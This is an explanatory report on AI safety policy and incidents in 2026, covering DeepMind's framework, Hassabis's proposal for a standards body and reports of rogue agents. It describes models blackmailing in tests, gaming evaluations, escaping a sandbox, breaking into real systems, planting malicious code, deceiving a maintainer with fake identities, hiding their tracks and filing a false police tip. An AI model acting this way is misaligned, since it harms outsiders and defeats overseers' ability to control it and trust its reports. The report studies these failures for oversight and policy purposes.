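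Salib also disputes the criticism that the situations are unrealistic. He points out that companies replace their AI models all the time, so models will often face something like Kyle's decision. Replacement is common, but the affair, the deadline and the lack of any other option are much less common. Even rare situations can matter when there are enough agents. If such a situation came up once in a million tasks, a company whose agents did 100 million tasks a day would encounter it 100 times daily.

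A subtler problem is that a model may realize it is being tested. Anthropic asked models to consider this possibility before acting, and they misbehaved less when they suspected the scenario was fake. Salib concludes that models may behave worse in real deployments than in the laboratory. His inference is reasonable, but it assumes that a model that does not mention a test is treating the situation as real, when it could be treating it as fiction.

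Anthropic's later work supports that third possibility. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail. They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, with hardly any examples of an agent using tools. In that unfamiliar setting, a model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted the way it expected an AI in such a story to act. It behaved even worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

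So the critics seem to be partly right about the cause. Claude may have been playing a role, with no settled wish to survive. That offers limited reassurance, because an agent with access to a real company's email would send a real threat either way. But the cause affects what developers should do, because they can fill a gap in training.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like those in the tests, but its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also discussed its values brought the rate down to about 3%. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as 28 times as much training on test-like situations. The team thinks training that explains why an action is wrong carries over to new situations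 better than training that demonstrates the right action.

Developers can also make a model pass such a test without making it much safer. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenes like the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenes. By May 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic was reporting perfect scores on the test for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. Soon afterwards, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described new failures in models from several companies, including sabotaged code and help with fraud.

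### DeepMind's technical answer

Thirty people, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg but not Hassabis, signed the 2025 paper on AGI safety. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment, the same division as Hassabis's two worries. Shah and colleagues count harm as misalignment only when the system causes it "knowingly", against its developer's intent. They use the word loosely, saying a system knows something if the information is anywhere inside it or in its training, as a person might have a bias without being aware of it.

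An agent that runs a power grid might overload a line by mistake because it did not know the line needed repairs. Hassabis wants guardrails that agents cannot breach even accidentally, but Shah and colleagues leave such accidents out of their plan. They expect ordinary safety engineering to handle them, as it does human error, and think these accidents are much less likely to cause a catastrophe.

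To prevent misuse, DeepMind would test whether a model has dangerous abilities and, if it did, train it to refuse harmful requests, limit access to it, monitor its use and protect it from theft. To guard against misalignment, DeepMind would first try to train a system that pursues the right goal, then restrict and monitor it as if the training had failed, much as a bank guards against a dishonest employee.

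Training a system to pursue the right goal becomes difficult once it is more capable than the people who judge it. Shah and colleagues give the example of someone trying to judge whether a move by AlphaGo is good. Commentators faced this problem when they mistook move 37 for an error. One proposal is to have two copies of the system look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to a human judge. The judge then only has to follow the criticism, which should be easier than finding the flaw unaided. This depends on the copies exposing each other's flaws, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the copies might collude instead.

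Hassabis never told Abram what evidence would convince him that no system could get round its guardrails. The paper discusses several kinds of safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The easiest to make is that the system is too weak to do severe harm even if it tried. That argument still worked in 2025, but Shah and colleagues warned that it might soon fail. A developer could then argue that people would notice harmful behaviour in time to stop it, or that training has given the system the right goal. Goal misgeneralization weakens the second argument, because nobody can show that training covered every situation the system will meet. Only a thorough understanding of how the finished system works would come close to supporting Hassabis's "no way", and the researchers said they were far from having it.

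They describe the whole plan as a research agenda with many problems still to solve. Two months earlier, Anca Dragan, one of the authors, who led AI safety at DeepMind, had told a conference in Paris that "we don't necessarily have the tools today" to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions.

Preventing AI from going rogue could also make misuse worse. Hassabis wants AI systems to do "exactly what they've been told to do", but a system that did so would also obey a terrorist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods of aligning AI probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse for this sort of reason. They think this conflict is avoidable in principle, and recommend good governance and methods that limit what a system can do. DeepMind trains its models to refuse some instructions, so even a well-behaved model will not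 do exactly what every user says, and the developer has to decide whose instructions the model should follow.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

DeepMind's working rules for powerful models are in its Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions since May 2024. Version 3.0, in September 2025, drew attention for addressing the danger that a model might resist being shut down, as Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). As of July 2026, the latest version listed was 3.1, dated 17 April.

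Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses thresholds called critical capability levels. A model reaches one when it could contribute to severe harm without added protections. For misuse, DeepMind assesses whether a model could substantially help with a cyberattack or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and whether it could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a harmful scale. It also assesses how far models can automate AI research. A model reaches the highest level in that category when it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

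Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One of them, for "stealth and situational awareness", is close to Hassabis's worry about AI going rogue. A model reaches this threshold when it is good enough at learning about its own situation and getting round basic oversight that DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

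DeepMind commits to checking each new frontier model against these levels before its first release outside the company. If the model has reached one, an internal body must decide that the remaining risk is acceptable before release. At a critical level, release also requires a safety case. For the levels on AI research and stealth, the same review covers high-risk uses inside Google. This matters because a misaligned model could do damage before any customer sees it. If a model poses a serious danger to the public that DeepMind has not dealt with, the company "aims" to share information with the relevant governments.

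The framework gives DeepMind considerable discretion. The company can skip the full check for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. When it judges the risk of misuse, it can also consider whether a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker protections, since its own release would then add little danger. Each addition may indeed be small, but if every laboratory reasons this way, they will all end up following the standard of the least careful one.

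No outsider has to approve any of these decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomed the new thresholds but criticized the framework's reliance on internal judgement and called its governance section thin. That section is one paragraph long and does not name the people or committees who decide. DeepMind says its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

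The thresholds mostly measure what a model can do, which is easier to test than what it will do. But when DeepMind decides whether to release a model capable of undermining human control, it may accept the risk if it thinks the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would lead it to try. Judging that requires tests of behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a model can do well on one such test and still misbehave elsewhere. Hassabis asked for guardrails that a system cannot get round, whereas DeepMind's framework requires the risk to be at a level that DeepMind itself considers acceptable.

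## Hassabis's July 2026 plan for testing frontier models

Under DeepMind's own framework, the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. On 14 July 2026, three weeks before Google announced his change of job, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that an outside body test the most capable models from every company. Eventually, failing the tests would keep a model off the American market. This was a much fuller answer to Abram's question about what governments should do than he had given her in the spring, when he said only that he wanted more research and more cooperation.

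### The "precious window"

Hassabis writes that AGI is "probably only a few short years away". He gives no date, but the phrase fits his other recent forecasts, most of which are for around 2030. He expects AGI to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and calls the time before it arrives a "precious window" for deciding how to use it.

He lists the dangers roughly in the order he expects them. Frontier models already cause trouble for cybersecurity, and nuclear and biological threats may follow soon. He also sees a need "on the horizon" for safeguards to keep control of "increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems". This adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then do the same, to his worry about AI going rogue. Hassabis doesn't explain why it would make control harder, but speed is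 probably part of the reason. If new versions arrive faster than people can test them, a flaw could pass through several generations before anyone finds it.

Hassabis is confident that researchers can deal with the technical risks, but only if they have "the time and space", which he says they lack because companies and countries are racing each other. Nobody knows what will happen and even the experts disagree, so he recommends "cautious optimism". Uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but his optimism rests on little more than his belief in human ingenuity.

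Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, was annoyed that Hassabis glossed over what the experts disagree about. According to Soares, they are arguing over whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5% or at least 50%. Hassabis signed the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but his essay does not use the word "extinction".

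### How the Standards Body would work

Hassabis wants the United States to set up a Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA, and the stockbrokers fund it. AI companies would likewise pay most of the Standards Body's costs. Hassabis argues that it would need a lot of money to hire first-rate experts and run tests on large numbers of computers.

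Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis went beyond the essay by describing a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

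To decide which models to test, the Standards Body would first choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab", a title Hassabis expects companies to regard as an honour. The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, secure their computers, vet important staff and fund enough safety research.

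At first, laboratories would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Hassabis's wording would allow a company to submit a model a week before launch and still comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports the period as "at least 30 days", which would be a stronger rule.

The reviewers would test what a model could contribute to cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious harm. They would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security was involved. When testing agents, they could also look for deception and attempts to get round guardrails. They would check that a model watermarked the images it made and wrote out its reasoning in words people could read.

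Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter or so and dropping any that have become too easy. The laboratories would help design the first tests, and later the body would write its own "held-out" tests, which developers would not see beforehand. A company that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it much safer, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail test.

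Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a Frontier-class model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The requirement could also apply to foreign and open models, while less capable models would remain exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running "before year-end".

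Hassabis's short essay leaves some of the hardest decisions to the future board. He does not say what score would count as a pass, who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, what would trigger a slowdown, or whether a laboratory could refuse one.

### Which parts deal with AI going rogue

Most of Hassabis's proposals clearly address one of the two worries he described to Abram more than the other, though he does not group them that way.

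| Part of the plan | Main worry | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of cyber and biological capabilities | Misuse | Show what a criminal could do with the model |
| Better security and staff vetting | Misuse | Make the model harder to steal |
| Watermarks | Misuse | Help people recognise AI-generated images |
| Tests for deception and for bypassing guardrails | Going rogue | Catch a model acting against its instructions |
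| Readable reasoning | Going rogue | Let people check how an agent reached a decision |
| Held-out tests | Both | Make it harder to train a model for the test |
| Coordinated slowdown | Both | Give researchers time to fix a problem |

Misuse and rogue behavior overlap, since a model that is good at hacking could help a criminal or use the same skill to break out of its own restrictions. But the plan covers misuse in more detail and in firmer language. Hassabis writes that reviews "should" include tests of dangerous capabilities, while tests of agents "could" look for deception and broken guardrails. In 2024 he wanted tests for deception more than any others, and the reasoning he gave then implies that they should be compulsory.

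Keeping reasoning readable may be the most useful of these proposals for catching an agent that goes rogue. Palisade's researchers could follow o1-preview's cheating at chess by reading its scratchpad. If the model had done the same thinking in internal numbers that nobody could interpret, they would have seen only the altered position. But written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, and punishing a model for what it writes might teach it to write something else.

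### Amodei's agency and Altman's forum

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had also published proposals that summer. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares their proposals and Hassabis's with existing regulators. Amodei's is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, and Altman's on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

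| Proposal | Model | Who would be in charge | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | FINRA | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | None at first, then a compulsory pass for the US market |
| Amodei | FAA | A federal agency | Could block a release from the first day |
| Altman | IAEA | A US-led international forum | Could use access to models and markets to enforce its standards |

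All three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before their public release, and none wanted a broad crackdown on AI. They disagreed mainly over how much power to give the government. Companies that wanted a lenient examiner would have less influence over Amodei's agency, because they would not be paying it. But the agency would be more exposed to politics, because it could use its power to stop a harmless model whose maker had annoyed the president. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controlled.

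A dangerous model can come from any country, so in that respect Altman's proposal fits the problem best, but it also needs the most international agreement. The positions moved closer together in September, when OpenAI said it was working with Google and Anthropic on a version of Hassabis's plan, which Altman had called "thoughtful".

### An industry that pays its own examiners

The proposal won support from people who seldom agree. Kahn lists Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who praised it. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, usually opposes regulation but preferred the proposal to direct government regulation of frontier models.

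Critics asked whether the companies would in effect be supervising themselves. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* doubted that a body funded by the laboratories could tell them to stop. FINRA's record supports this doubt. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply properly. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. According to Kahn, a consulting firm searched public records and found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

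Hassabis would presumably reply that federal supervision and independent board members would keep the body honest, and that a government office could not match the salaries AI companies pay. Industry funding need not give companies control if the law fixes the fees and the companies can't withdraw them, but he does not say that the law would do this. The problem could also be worse than at FINRA, which collects money from thousands of firms. If three or four laboratories provided most of the budget, each would have much more influence.

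Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called the plan "self-serving", and a reader commenting on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus wondered if Google merely wanted to slow down rivals that had overtaken it. But those same rivals welcomed the plan warmly, which is hard to explain if they had the most to lose from it.

Yoshua Bengio had a more practical objection. He understood why Hassabis wanted to begin with voluntary reviews, but he wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis does propose a network of outside auditors, but he has no timetable for making the tests compulsory. Without one, companies could keep finding reasons why the tests were not ready indefinitely.

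### What a passed test would prove

Another reader of Marcus's newsletter objected that nobody can test a language model enough to declare it safe. A little arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose reviewers set an agent 1,000 separate tasks and it never breaches a guardrail. If its true chance of a breach on each task is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^1000

This is about 5% when p is 0.003, or 0.3%. The reviewers can be fairly confident that the agent breaches its guardrails in fewer than 3 tasks per 1,000, but not that it never does. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, it could still breach its guardrails in almost 3,000 of them.

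Even that conclusion assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the agent behaves the same way in both. A third commenter compared the problem to Volkswagen's cars, which contained software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Secret tests that keep changing would be harder to recognise but also harder for outsiders to check, and a company that failed one might reasonably complain that it could not see why.

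Testing is still useful. Reviewers who found one serious breach in 1,000 tasks would have a good reason to delay a release. Passing wouldn't prove a model safe, and Hassabis never claims it would. But he told Abram that there must be "no way" for an agent to get round its guardrails, and nothing in the July plan could establish that.

Timing is a bigger weakness, because by the time of the pre-release review a company may have used the model internally for months, perhaps to help build the next one. Aaron Scher, a researcher on AI governance, pointed out that much of the risk comes from this internal use. In October the UK's AI Security Institute also warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were emerging earlier, during development. Kahn reports that OpenAI had already paused one unreleased model after it got round guardrails in ways the company's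 existing evaluations had not captured.

A 30-day review before launch would come too late for a case like that, and would never happen if a company never released its best model. Only the coordinated slowdown and the general advice on security and research would affect what a laboratory does before it has a product to sell. DeepMind's own framework is better on this point because it covers some high-risk uses inside Google.

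### Models below the threshold

Hassabis's plan exempts models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities. This only partly answers the charge of regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to hold back smaller competitors, though according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, it avoids the charge. A start-up would face the full tests as soon as it built a model good enough to compete, without the lawyers and security teams that Google has. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails but objected to who would write them.

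The exemption could also leave dangerous models untested. Hassabis wants the threshold to "keep pace with evolving AI capabilities". If that means raising it as the best models improve, a model that needed testing in 2026 might fall below it in 2028 while remaining just as useful to a terrorist. He told Axios that open-source models that no government could control might have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months. The body could solve part of this problem by keeping a fixed threshold for each dangerous capability.

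A compulsory pass would have other gaps because it would work by controlling access to the American market. That access matters to a foreign company that wants American customers. But Kahn notes that the requirement would not stop a government from building a powerful model for its own army, and someone who releases a model for free from another country may not care about the American market.

### The argument for a ban

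Some critics thought Hassabis's plan was too weak for the danger he described. Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, wrote that "we need to prohibit superintelligence, not give industry regulatory power". By superintelligence he means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Scher called the plan "far too little too late" and wanted governments to halt the creation of superintelligence through a long-term international treaty. He doubted that the Standards Body could enforce a slowdown or even verify that one was happening.

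Their argument is strong because it starts from things Hassabis believes. He thinks AGI is a few years away, that companies are advancing faster than they can understand their own systems, and that researchers need more time. Reviews of up to 30 days would give them little more. Soares also complained that there was no plan for what to do once a model turned out to be dangerous. That is a little unfair, since the compulsory system would keep the model off the American market and the body could call for a slowdown, although the developer would still have the model.

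Hassabis would probably repeat his objection to the 2023 pause letter, that only the signatories would stop and nobody could check. A treaty with inspections would answer that objection if the United States and China both accepted it, but in 2026 neither showed much sign of wanting to. Leahy and Scher would probably reply that their proposal is politically difficult because leaders such as Hassabis keep offering governments something easier.

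To enforce a ban, governments would also have to determine which systems it covered, measure how close a model was to the limit, and notice if a company crossed it. That would require much of the expertise that Hassabis wants to assemble. Someone who favours a ban could therefore support the Standards Body as a first step, though there is a danger that politicians would go no further.

### The voluntary framework in Washington

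The American government had begun asking for early access to models before Hassabis published his plan. In June, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, directing a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for giving the government access up to 30 days before release. De Mooy criticised its secrecy in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the framework was voluntary, focused on models with strong cyber abilities and gave officials no power to approve or block a launch.

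The same month, officials found that power in an export-control order, which they used to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without any established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". By early July, the government and AI companies were negotiating standards for future releases, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

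The first stage of Hassabis's plan, a voluntary review of up to 30 days, closely resembled something the government was already doing. The plan would have added tests for deception, an independent board and an eventual power to refuse. It might also have made the process more open. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued for "verifiable evidence" instead of "institutional faith".

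### What became of the Standards Body

For a few weeks the proposal seemed likely to succeed. Kahn, citing Bloomberg, wrote on 21 July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body under the SEC and that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. Two days later the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration might soon agree.

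The White House drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration. Gold (2026) writes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against a standards body. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, also opposed new rules and said that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science". Trump called warnings about AI "hoaxes". 李 writes in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

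OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went ahead with plans for a standards body. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI credits the idea to Hassabis. That month he also supported Amodei's call to slow the pace of AI development. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

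The standards authority would write common rules on how laboratories test a model before launch, what they disclose when something goes wrong and who is qualified to audit them. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found no account of how it would enforce these rules. The planners had not decided whether the authority would test models itself, and they did not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round.

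The new authority's name and much of its work are close to what Hassabis proposed, but the absence of government oversight is a serious change. FINRA can discipline a broker because it is backed by the law and the SEC. Without similar backing, the new authority could publish standards and embarrass a company that ignored them, but it could not keep a model off the market.

Five days after that report, the White House announced a different arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", promising independent audits and better internal controls. The commitment is voluntary, and Duball covered it under the headline *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters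 that the companies were "going to be policing each other". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a route to self-regulation, though questions remained open.

Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). His Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, started work in October. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told laboratories to disclose incidents in which their models went rogue.

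The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company is now supposed to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. It should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aims to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. According to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That aim is closer to Hassabis's worry about AI going rogue than the June framework's focus on cyber abilities was.

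Still, each company will choose its own auditor and write its own internal standards. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline. In early December 2026, the United States had no common test that a frontier model must pass before release, and there was no known report that the laboratories' own standards authority had opened. Hassabis had wanted his version running by the end of that month.

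## Rogue agents and the dispute over them, April to December 2026

In March 2026, Hassabis told Abram that AI systems might go rogue "in the next two, three, four years". By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had each reported that AI agents in security tests had attacked real computers or people outside the tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack those targets.

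That makes these cases different from misuse. In September, Google's security researchers described criminals who had used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The agents fixed technical problems without supervision, but they were carrying out the criminals' plan.

In April, Anthropic put a model called Claude Mythos Preview in a sandbox and told it to try to escape. The model escaped, messaged the researcher in charge, and published details of its actions online, as Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports. This episode is harder to classify because the model was following instructions when it escaped but went further than the reported instruction when it published the details. The escape itself is evidence of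 the model's skill and little else.

### Break-ins during hacking exercises

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI it was testing internally had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* attributes the breach to one model, while Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes it to several. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. On 30 July it reported three intrusions, and in September it reported a fourth.

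All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems were in bounds.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. An unnamed research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it worked out that they were real. Its stopping may have been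 luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode from various points.

In August, Anthropic found the fourth intrusion, which had happened in January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outside system, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it stopped only when it had used up its allotted tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. Hassabis said "That's not today's systems" in March, two months after an AI system had done something of the kind and before Anthropic knew about it.

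In July Anthropic had described the intrusions as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. In September it withdrew that explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the rest of the task, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 was more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

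Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, its term for interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Opus 4.7 is easier to excuse than Mythos 5, which had plenty of information and misread it. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions would probably have helped.

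### The UK institute's July test

AISI tests advanced AI models for the British government. In late July it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

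In the most serious run, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It looked for a way in through a public software project, researched its maintainers and submitted a change containing malicious code. It then created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful code.

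The maintainer refused the change. Another member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no real-world harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice unusual traffic until the morning of 28 July. It then stopped every run within an hour.

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to finish the job. Mistakes in some of the task descriptions had led it to believe the task couldn't be solved within the rules. Those mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. The institute had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed a model with safety training would not need to be told.

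It is therefore debatable whether the agent disobeyed anyone. Hassabis wants AI systems to do "exactly what they've been told to do". Nobody had told this one not to deceive strangers, although any human security tester would have known not to.

The run also makes Anthropic's September findings about its own four incidents less reassuring. Anthropic had found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. In AISI's test, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. The edited posts also hid the agent's purpose, though from the project's maintainers and not from AISI.

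### Replaying the attack

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine Mythos 5 runs. AISI concentrated on the worst run and replayed it in a simulation with no internet connection.

An agent on a long task produces more text than it can process at once, so software periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and four colleagues edited the summary from just before the attack. They added up to 16 details suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

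With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. After the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, the model continued in 3 of 25 trials, which is consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 31%. Operators would normally put such an order in the main instructions, not in a summary, where it might carry less weight. Even so, those three trials are the clearest case of outright disobedience in the investigation.

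When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for thinking he was part of the exercise. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project, although many human programmers keep one. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulated world, although the date was correct. Every bad argument the researchers identified supported continuing the attack, which they call "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish its task, but they didn't have the information about its training to check.

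They also wanted to know whether Mythos 5 was unusual, so they gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a specified target. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than that target.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
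| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

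GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it could not see how to make an attack work, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it shouldn't attack. GPT-6 Astra's result is the hardest to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly noted that its tools were returning invented results, so it may have treated the exercise as a game. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in about three quarters of its runs, so its true rate could be higher.

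Anthropic got much higher figures for its newer models in its own replay. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The only solution in Anthropic's exercise was outside the permitted scope, which may explain much of the difference. How often a model goes rogue depends so heavily on whether it has an acceptable way to finish the job that no single percentage can describe it.

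### A false tip to the police

The best-known incident of the autumn was much less dangerous. On 18 July, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips. The model filled in the form, claiming to recall "someone matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description.

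Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms in general. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the department criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

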